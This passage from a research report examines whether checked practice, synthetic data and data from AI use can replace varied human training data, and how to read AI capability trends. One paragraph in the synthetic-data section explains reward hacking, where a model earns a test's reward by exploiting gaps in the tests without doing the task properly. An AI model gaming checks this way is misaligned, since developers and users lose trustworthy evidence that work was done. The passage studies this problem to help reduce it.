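Repeating and rewriting text only reuses what people have already recorded. A model can also practise by attempting problems, getting the attempts graded by an outside check, and training on the results. How far this practice can replace varied human examples depends on what the check adds and which problems the model can already solve some of the time.

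### What a check adds

Suppose a model gives inconsistent answers when asked for the 40th prime number, and developers collect 1,000 of its guesses. Training the model on all of them would only teach it to answer as it already tends to. If a short program calculates that the answer is 173 and developers keep only the guesses that match, the training data now contains an answer the model could not reliably produce.

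Proof checkers, software tests and the rules of a game all work out consequences of things people already know, so they can lead a model to results that nobody has written down. But they cannot reveal the boiling point of a new compound, which takes a laboratory measurement.

A pass-or-fail check gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt on average, the same as a fair coin toss, and only when success and failure are equally likely beforehand. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. If it never succeeds, the check adds nothing. By contrast, a worked solution from a person or a stronger model can convey an entire method at once.

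### Why practice worked so well for AlphaZero

The best-known success of checked practice is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and used the results to get better at choosing moves and predicting who would win. It then beat the strongest programs of the time, so a system can surpass human examples if it has a good enough check.

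Board games are unusually well suited to learning from checked practice. Their rules provide an exact simulation that takes very little compute to run, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaZero's opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the results stayed informative at every level of skill.

AlphaZero could also start without human examples, because a chess position has only a few dozen legal moves and random play sometimes ends in checkmate. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and random tokens would practically never form a correct proof. So the model has to learn from human text before it can practise, and what it can practise depends on what that text contained.

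### Attempt, check, reinforce

Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Verifiable rewards can come from passed tests and valid proofs, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists satisfied constraints and simulator scores.

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic training loop. The training software picks a problem, and the model writes several solutions. A verifier marks each correct solution 1 and each wrong one 0. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so, and moves on to another problem. Nobody has to write example solutions, but somebody or something must supply the problems and a way to mark them.

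In GRPO, a common version of this method, the strength of the adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the others for the same problem:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +2.65, so a rarer success is reinforced more strongly. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

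### How selection narrows the attempts

Suppose a model has three methods for solving a geometry problem, and each new version learns to imitate only the previous version's correct attempts. Each method's share of the new version's attempts is then proportional to its previous share times its success rate.

| Method | Share at first | Success rate | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60% | 50% | 95% |
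| Similar triangles | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Reflection | 10% | 20% | 0.002% |

Overall success rises from 44 to 49.5 percent. Meanwhile, reflection falls from one attempt in ten to about one in 60,000.

The loss shows up on a different problem that only reflection can solve, again with a 20 percent success rate. If the model picks its methods in the same proportions on this problem, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts falls from 87 percent before the first round to about 0.03 percent after ten rounds. This example leaves out that real training also improves how well a model carries out each method, but researchers have found the same combination of better single attempts and a narrower range of solvable problems in language models.

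### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct, and varied *k* from one to hundreds or more. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

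The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained one's when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised one-attempt success on the practice problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily. The original model also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing abilities more reliable and added no fundamentally new ones.

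Even if they are right, practice could still improve models a lot. With all six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's success rate in one attempt was more than 40 points below the original model's success rate in 256 attempts. But the original model's 256-attempt rate would then be a ceiling, and progress from practice would level off as models approached it.

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that trained models do better at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand. Of 25 hard school-level problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning,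 compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The sample is small, but it suggests that luck is an unlikely explanation there. Luck is also unlikely to explain the same pattern in their programming results, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on more kinds of problems and with several measures to keep it exploring. Its developers reported that this substantially expanded what the model could do. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked the claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question.

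The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but they should roughly balance. Individual tasks went different ways:

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
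| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The graph-colouring result is a large practical improvement, even though the starting model could already find every answer given enough attempts. On three other tasks, the first version of the ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts tested, so training seems to have expanded the range of problems it can solve to some extent. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, in areas where the starting model had probably had less practice.

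Controlled experiments help to explain why some studies find new abilities and others don't. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew what was in each model's training data. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Further practice on that range raised the success rate on a single attempt but not within 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could only just solve, raised both rates on harder problems, including some with up to 20 operations. An answer counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

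Most tests in the dispute use mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining already covers heavily. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why the models in those studies gained no new abilities. Practice expands what a model can do if pretraining left room for improvement and the problems are hard but not impossible for the model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, describe how more reliable steps can add up to a new ability. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem in only 0.24 percent of attempts and would usually fail 128 times in a row. If practice raises each step to 70 percent, the model solves the problem in 17 percent of attempts. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in four artificial systems of algebra. The models' success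 on problems with two to five operations closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps.

On this account, both sides describe the same process at different levels. The model may learn no new step, but it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, and those problems can serve as practice for the next round, which would let gains compound. This account could also explain the results in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where models made almost no progress on unfamiliar programming puzzles for a long time and then quickly mastered them. The paper treats this as the discovery of new procedures. But if a problem takes ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 80 to 95 percent raises overall success from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent, which would also look like a breakthrough.

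Results from 2026 still differ. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training. Its one-attempt success on school mathematics rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and its success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already there. The starting figure of 94.5 percent fits that reading, but the 2.4-point rise could equally be a small expansion in what the model can solve. Wu and colleagues found that an OLMo model of the same size gained 83 questions and lost 104 across a broader set of mathematics tests.

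*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested whether practice only makes a model's likely answers more likely. It sharpened the original model's probabilities without any training, but this did not consistently reproduce the gains from practice on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The training that comes before practice also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), practice increased the range of problems a model could solve within 32 attempts if it came straight after pretraining, but not if the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions.

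### What practice needs from the training data

Practice on a rare kind of problem works only if the original training data included enough examples of it. Zhang and colleagues gave their models problems that used the same arithmetic in two contexts, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. One context was common in pretraining and the other was rare. When the rare context made up 0.1 percent of the data or less, later practice on it failed. When it made up 1 percent, practice succeeded even on the hardest problems, although pretraining had included only the simplest problems in that context.

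A small amount of varied data can therefore help a model far more if the model also practices, and losing that data can keep the model from learning a whole area through practice. But 1 percent is not a general threshold. It was roughly 100 million tokens in this experiment, which would be a millionth of a collection of 100 trillion tokens. The experiment does not show whether the share or the amount matters.

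Worked examples can also teach a model solutions it would not find through practice. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues trained copies of one model either to imitate worked solutions or to practise on the same collection of problems. On Minerva, the copy trained by practice scored higher with one attempt (40.8 percent to 36.0 percent), while the copy trained by imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9 percent to 55.2 percent).

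Cai and colleagues combined a teacher's examples with practice. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the limit of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's reasoning on 20 of them, and then let it practise. Across five models, the success rate within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary practice lowered it by 0.5. So very few well-chosen examples can be enough, but the missing ideas still came from a teacher.

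### Slowing the loss of variety

Researchers often measure variety by the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model nearly always makes the same choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Rewarded choices became more probable, so the agent tried fewer alternatives and had fewer chances to discover a better one.

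The narrowing can be easy to see in a model's responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the original model's 16 responses to a competition problem had 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model's had 3.2. Responses with identical openings can still lead to different solutions, so the drop in openings overstates the loss of methods.

One remedy is to add a reward for entropy. In preliminary experiments for *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), making this reward five times as large prevented the collapse more effectively and improved test results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the decline in entropy to the tokens that training makes more probable, and adjusts their weight. It finds that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based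 LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that favour answers the model has seldom given. These methods address the neglect of rare correct solutions, which *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also tries to correct.

But high entropy can also mean that a model is choosing at random. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that Clip-Higher, a popular remedy that lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster, prevents the early collapse but not a later stall in performance. The paper also warns that too much entropy obscures the training signal with noise.

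Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful variety. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less certain about individual tokens while their final answers became more alike, as if they had learned many wordings for one solution. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's randomness until its entropy matched the original model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts. Remedies that preserve only entropy may therefore fail to preserve rare methods. The diversity of training data is among the factors that govern entropy, according to work cited in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026).

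### Checks on synthetic data

Developers can also use a checker to filter synthetic data before ordinary training. Yunzhen Feng and others argued in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that even an imperfect checker can prevent synthetic data from making models worse. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. About 87 percent of the accepted answers are then right. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the figure stays at 60 percent, however strict it is.

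A model that reviews its own work may end up in the second situation. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four programming models on their own output for five rounds. Each round used 5,000 generated programs. In some runs, fixed rules selected the programs, and in others the model selected them with its own scores. Every model ended below its starting point under every method. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on two sets of programming problems:

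| Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before repeated training | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| No selection | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Program compiles | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Model's own rating | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires outside verification. Their results only weakly support this, since the model's own rating gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The outside checks were also limited. One tested whether Python could compile the program, and the other checked its length and repetition, so a program that adds two numbers when the task was to multiply them would pass both.

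These checks were independent of the model, but they did not test whether a program solved its task, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on programs that pass a proper set of tests. It does show how self-review can fail. In the clearest case, the model's confidence in its own programs rose while fewer of them were correct. Song and colleagues also prove that if a model gives the same rating to everything it is likely to write, selecting by those ratings has no effect. That leaves the kind of unchecked training that can lead to model collapse.

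Even a good checker misses some errors, and repeated selection favours answers that contain them. If a set of tests never tries an empty list, a model can learn to write programs that crash on one. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward without doing the task properly. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by also rewarding correct intermediate steps, which they could do only because they had a correct solution to compare them with.

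### Tasks that models set themselves

Checked practice still needs a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and others had one model invent and solve programming puzzles. For example, the model might have to predict a program's output for a given input, which a computer can check by running the program. The model earned a reward for inventing puzzles that it could solve only some of the time, so the difficulty rose with its ability, much as AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it. No person wrote any of the puzzles, but the model had already learned from human text and code.

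*ReSyn* goes beyond single puzzles by automatically creating practice environments that each pair questions with a verifier. If better models can build better environments, progress could compound, since each generation would create harder practice for the next.

Difficulty is easier to reward than variety. A model rewarded for making puzzles harder can use longer lists or more steps without any new idea. *Absolute Zero* prompts its model to write puzzles unlike earlier ones, which may help. But every puzzle is still a program that a computer can run, so even a million of them would give no practice in a task like calming an angry customer. Experiments by Raventós and colleagues suggest that variety matters, since their small models generalised to new tasks only after training on thousands of distinct tasks.

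### New theorems as evidence

New mathematics is a stricter test of learning from practice than a benchmark, because the proof of a new theorem cannot have been in the training data. Proof assistants such as Lean can check each logical step without relying on the model or the company that built it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had already proved it. An announced proof is much weaker evidence if neither a proof assistant nor outside mathematicians have checked it.

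A verified proof would show that a model can produce knowledge that was not in its training text, but not how much practice contributed. The model might have combined methods it learned from human text, although a new combination of old steps is still a new ability by Wang and colleagues' standard. It might also have succeeded once in thousands of attempts. To measure what practice added, researchers would need to test the model as it was before practice on the same problem, with the same number of attempts.

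### Where checks are slow or missing

Games, programming and much of mathematics allow quick checks, but checks are slower when they have to wait for a real-world result. If each training step required a week-long laboratory experiment, the 250 steps that narrowed the search agent's choices would take almost five years. Running many experiments at once provides more results per step but doesn't make the steps shorter. A simulator can be faster, but a model that practises in one may also learn the simulator's errors.

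Many broad skills have no automatic check. A program can count the words in a eulogy, but it can't check whether the eulogy would comfort the family. Developers can ask people to rate such work, which again requires human data, or use another model as the judge, which may share the first model's mistakes. Skills from mathematics and programming, such as careful step-by-step reasoning, might carry over to other work. But Wang and colleagues found that training for a higher average reward sometimes made models worse at particular problems, even single-step ones. Unchecked skills are especially vulnerable to this, because the reward doesn't fall when they get worse.

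## Would less varied data slow progress permanently or only delay it?

Repeating data, rewriting it and training on practice with checked answers can replace only some of the human data that might be lost. The long-run effect of losing the rest depends on how data contributes to capability. If poorer data only wastes part of the compute, developers are set back once and then progress at the same rate as before. If it makes every further gain in compute or efficiency improve capability less, the gap from where they would have been grows each year. If some skills depend on information found only in the missing data, those skills eventually stop improving while others continue to improve.

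### A one-time setback

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a loss of variety makes every training run only as good as one with a tenth of its effective compute. For comparison, the newest web data in Patel and Han's experiment was worth 12 times as much compute as the oldest, at least for small models.

The delay depends on how fast effective compute grows. If efficiency triples every year while training compute stays fixed, making up a tenfold loss of effective compute takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it quadruples while efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the delay is about 11 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective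 compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (one natural-log unit), so a tenfold loss lowers the score by about 15 points, nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Compounding lengthens the delay, because a less capable model also contributes less to research. If each point on the index adds 9 percent to research effort, losing 1 percent of effective compute eventually leads to a further loss of 0.56 percent through weaker research, then another 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent including the original loss. The delay therefore grows from 11 months to about two years, or from 2.1 years to almost five. With the smaller productivity gains in METR's survey, it grows by at most 40 percent. But if each loss led to an equal or larger one, which is roughly the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the gap would widen indefinitely.

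This calculation assumes that the loss is a factor of ten at every scale. But losing rare species made a noticeable difference to the bird learner only after it had seen a great many examples, so losing rare cases could start as a small setback and get worse as models improve.

### A lower growth rate

Poorer data might also reduce how much capability each gain in effective compute adds. As another illustration, suppose the response falls from 6.5 points per natural-log unit to 4. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the index then rises by about 10 points a year instead of 16. Leaving out any feedback through research, the two kinds of loss compare as follows:

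| Years after the loss | Tenfold setback | Weaker response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points (11 months) behind | 6 points (5 months) behind |
| 5 | 15 points (11 months) behind | 31 points (1.9 years) behind |
| 10 | 15 points (11 months) behind | 62 points (3.8 years) behind |

A developer who compared the two after one year would think the setback was worse. Progress continues in both cases, since even the weaker response adds 10 points every year.

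A weaker response also makes self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach. With a response of 4 instead of 6.5, the threshold for each point on the index rises from about a 15 percent increase in research effort to 25 percent, while the estimated increase is 9 percent. The product of the three factors in the loop would fall from 0.56 to 0.35. AI could still cross the higher threshold later if research effort responds more and more strongly to capability, as Cunningham and colleagues expect.

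Theory gives some reason to expect smaller gains from scaling up if data becomes less varied. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, when rare cases become rarer in the training data, each doubling of the data removes a smaller share of the error. Past models show no sign of this. Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. But developers kept adding new text and improving their data as they scaled up, so this trend is weak evidence about what would happen if they no longer could.

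### A ceiling on some skills

A skill has a ceiling if neither compute nor better methods can make up for missing information, as with the learner whose photo archive lacked the rarer birds. Not every skill need have one. The research loop depends only on narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while models got no better at, say, settling a dispute between neighbours.

An average score can hide such a ceiling. Suppose an index averages ten skills that each gain 10 points a year, and then four of them stop improving. The index still rises by 6 points a year, which looks like a mild slowdown across all skills, even though four have plateaued and the other six are improving as fast as before.

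The stalled skills could also slow progress in the others indirectly. If customers mostly pay for broad skills, a stall in those skills limits how much revenue developers have to spend on chips and new data.

Some apparent ceilings may only be long delays. In Dohmatob and colleagues' model, error eventually falls at its old rate again if even a small share of the training data is complete, so the missing information delays progress by a large but fixed factor. A ceiling is permanent only if that information stays out of the training data altogether.

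### Better methods can stretch the data

Algorithmic progress could make up for a shortage of text if, as Ho and colleagues argue, most of it gets more out of each token. A method that triples what a model learns from each token makes 100 trillion tokens as useful as 300 trillion. If the whole threefold yearly gain in efficiency came from such methods, it would outpace the 2.4-fold yearly growth in training sets, and developers could keep improving models on a fixed stock of text.

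But part of that threefold gain came from better data, so a developer who can no longer find better data loses some of the efficiency growth that was supposed to make up for the shortage.

Getting more out of the same data can shorten a setback, and it can offset a lower growth rate if efficiency rises fast enough, but it can't raise a ceiling on progress.

### Data from AI use

More capable AI might also generate the data it needs. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which every task produces data that never go out of date and that make AI more productive at the same task. AI then takes over more tasks and produces more data.

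This loop can spread data across many tasks or concentrate it in a few, depending on how strongly data raises productivity and how readily buyers switch to whatever AI makes cheaper. Suppose AI has four times as much data on translation as on roof repair, which makes it twice as productive at translation and halves the relative price of translation. If people then buy twice as much translation as roof repair, translation adds twice as much new data, but to a stock four times as large, so roof-repair data grows faster in percentage terms and catches up. If people instead buy eight times as much translation as roof repair, translation data grows faster in percentage terms, and the ratio between the two stocks rises without limit.

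Farboodi and colleagues show that, when tasks don't share data, the first case ends with AI doing practically everything. The second case can end with AI doing only a small set of tasks very well, and its use would then produce an enormous amount of data with little variety.

Data from one task can also improve AI at others, for instance if data on roof repair improves AI at other building work. If chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, the model always ends in full automation. But if the chains are weak, a core of data-rich sectors may automate quickly, long before useful data reaches the rest of the economy.

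Even full automation arrives slowly in the basic model, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, a share of 10 percent in year 10 would fall to 5 percent by year 20 and 2.5 percent by year 40. But if the economy can also reinvest its output in more machines, growth becomes explosive, and the equations reach infinity in finite time.

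In the model, a completed task produces useful data even if an AI did the work. This is plausible when the data record what happened in the world, such as whether a delivery robot got up the stairs. It is doubtful when the only record is the AI's own text, because training on such text can lead to model collapse. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, starts from the opposite hypothesis, that AI has to train on data from human workers. If that is right, firms have a reason to keep paying people to do work that AI could do. In the paper's first results, workers in jobs exposed to AI gained relative to other workers, but they come from a business survey from 2022 and 2023, when AI could do much less.

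For this loop to speed up AI progress, capability has to raise economic output, output has to generate data, and the data has to raise capability. The first link still looks weak across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The link is stronger for AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. They can spend that money on data, but hardly any public figures show how much they spend.

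### Several different models instead of one

Variety can also come from differences between models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models that learn from a shared pool of text degrade less than one. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, so the total amount of data stayed the same. After training, each model wrote continuations of passages from its own share. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled these continuations, then divided them among the models for the next round of training. They repeated this until they had tested ten generations on real Wikipedia text.

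A single model did best at first, because it had all the data. For OPT-125M, it had the best average over the first three generations, but the group of four did best over all ten. The group of 16 started badly and then improved. With models nearly three times as large, the group of 16 did best over ten generations. That was the largest group tested, so an even larger one might do better.

Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, while text from a differently trained model can correct its mistakes. A simpler explanation is that each of the 16 models trains on only a sixteenth of the pool and so absorbs fewer of the pool's errors. Further experiments suggest that differences between models matter too. Two models that started from the same articles declined much as a single model did, while two that started from different articles did better.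 A pair combining OPT-125M and GPT-2 also beat a pair of identical models.

Most of the runs used only synthetic text after the first generation, and they used beam search, which discards unusual wording. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with real text, or sampling at random, made the single model decline less but hardly changed which number of models was best. The models were still tiny, and developers of leading models keep far more human text than these runs did. The result also suggests a conflict of interest, because a developer gets the best next model by training it on everything, while the benefit of keeping models different appears only after several generations and goes to everyone who uses the pool.

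Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical study of people who learn from AI. They compare one AI system that pools everyone's knowledge with several that train on local or topic-specific data. The specialised systems improve learning in every environment they consider. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

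### Whether people keep producing new knowledge

If people rely on AI for answers, they may stop producing the knowledge that future models would learn from. Andrew Peterson calls this danger "knowledge collapse", which he defines as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition and adds that AI answers are becoming easier to get than alternatives such as libraries.

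The narrowing can spread through text that people write themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. An AI detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, even though the model chose the films. The share of new web pages written by AI may therefore understate how much of their content comes from models.

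*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people's incentive to learn. To treat a patient, a doctor needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about that patient. Working through a difficult case produces both. The doctor benefits from the specific knowledge, while the small addition to general knowledge mostly benefits others. If an AI system supplies good advice about each patient, the doctor has less reason to work through difficult cases, so less is added to general knowledge. General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes, for instance when new diseases appear.

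Whether this stock of general knowledge merely shrinks or disappears depends on the elasticity of learning effort with respect to its reward. The critical value is 4. If general knowledge is already scarce and then halves, maintaining the smaller stock in the model takes only a quarter of the effort. But the reward for learning also falls, by about 29 percent, because specific knowledge is less useful without general knowledge. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough to maintain the smaller stock, so it recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and the stock shrinks further.

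If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can collapse once it falls too low, and it collapses from any starting point if AI advice is accurate enough. If it is below 4, more accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge but doesn't destroy it.

The number 4 comes from the model's assumptions about rewards and errors, not from data on how people behave. To exceed it, people would have to react very strongly, cutting their effort by more than a third when the reward for learning falls by 10 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that medical training requirements make effort less elastic. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds professional norms and curiosity as reasons people may keep learning, and stresses that the model predicts collapse only under certain conditions.

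There is some evidence that people contribute less when AI can answer instead. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies don't measure the elasticity. They also don't show that people have stopped learning. A programmer may still solve an unusual bug but not post the solution, which leaves it out of the data available to train AI.

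The people in the model are also all alike. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that it has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people value, and argues that a more realistic population would change the results on stability. The equations support part of this objection. If even a few people keep learning whatever the reward, they add to general knowledge in every period, so it can't fall to zero, though it could still settle at a low level. Acemoglu and colleagues find much the same when they let AI generate some general knowledge by itself.

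Payment could also matter. In the model, nobody earns anything by adding to general knowledge, but in reality universities pay researchers to do so, and AI developers pay experts for new training data. This paid work won't necessarily replace what people used to share for free, especially if the buyers keep the results private.

In this model, general knowledge means how accurately people understand a changing world, and it has an upper limit even without AI. The model can therefore predict a lower level of knowledge but not a lower long-run growth rate, so even a collapse in it would not directly show whether progress slows permanently.

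In its main version, AI advice also stays equally accurate while general knowledge disappears. In reality, if the advice got worse, people might have a reason to learn for themselves again. Anthropologists have studied a similar problem, known as Rogers' paradox. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but as more people copy, more of what they copy is out of date, so in the end the population does no better than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and others in which people could also copy an AI system that followed the population's average. The paradox remained unless people could learn for themselves after copying had failed. For that to work, people have to notice the failure, which is easier when a program crashes than when an answer leaves out an unusual case.

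## Does the record show compounding, and what tests would tell it from a plateau?

Compounding, a one-time setback, a lower growth rate and a ceiling would each produce a different curve in the record of AI progress. But that record consists mostly of test scores, and the shape of the curve depends on how researchers convert scores into a measure of capability.

### The same progress on two scales

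Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It can compare models that never took the same tests, because it estimates a capability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark, using the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and *a* determines how steeply the score rises with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method uses no dates or compute figures, but the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The ECI is the same quantity on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a site that charts the scores, describes that scale as arbitrary.

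METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts it fairly well:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

Adding 0.55 to *C* multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. Starting from GPT-4's estimated capability of 1.60, steady progress would look like this:

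| Years | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours |

The middle column rises in equal steps and the last column grows exponentially, but both describe the same progress. Neither shows acceleration, because the time horizon doubles at regular intervals whenever capability rises in a straight line. Acceleration would appear as an upward bend in the ECI or as shrinking doubling times. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for a change of pace.

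AI progress accelerated around 2024 on two measures. Epoch AI found that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

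Since then the best score has risen in a fairly straight line. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, it had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, held the record at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159 to 166. If the trend continued, a new record on 12 November 2026 would be about 168, probably between 164 and 174. The data don't include later models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

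A better training method would produce one bend followed by a new straight line. If AI's contribution to research were making progress faster and faster, the line should keep bending, although a recent bend would be hard to see because the scores have errors of about three points either way.

A set of tasks also can't measure a time horizon much longer than its longest tasks. If those take a person 20 hours and a model completes nearly all of them, the model's true horizon could be 30 hours or 300.

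### What growing inputs could produce alone

Both curves could arise without AI speeding up its own progress. At 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of effective compute, quadrupling training compute every year adds 9 points a year. To add the remaining 5, algorithmic efficiency needs to grow only about 2.2-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates. Tripling research staff and chips every year could plausibly achieve that without help from AI. The same 14 points a year would double the time horizon about every four months.

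Public figures may also miss some of the growth in inputs. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A trend line can't show how much of this growth is a larger input, since more chips are doing the work, and how much is feedback, since OpenAI presumably wouldn't use so many chips this way if its models were less useful.

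### A faster pace at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed researchers and saw data on compute and results from unreleased models.

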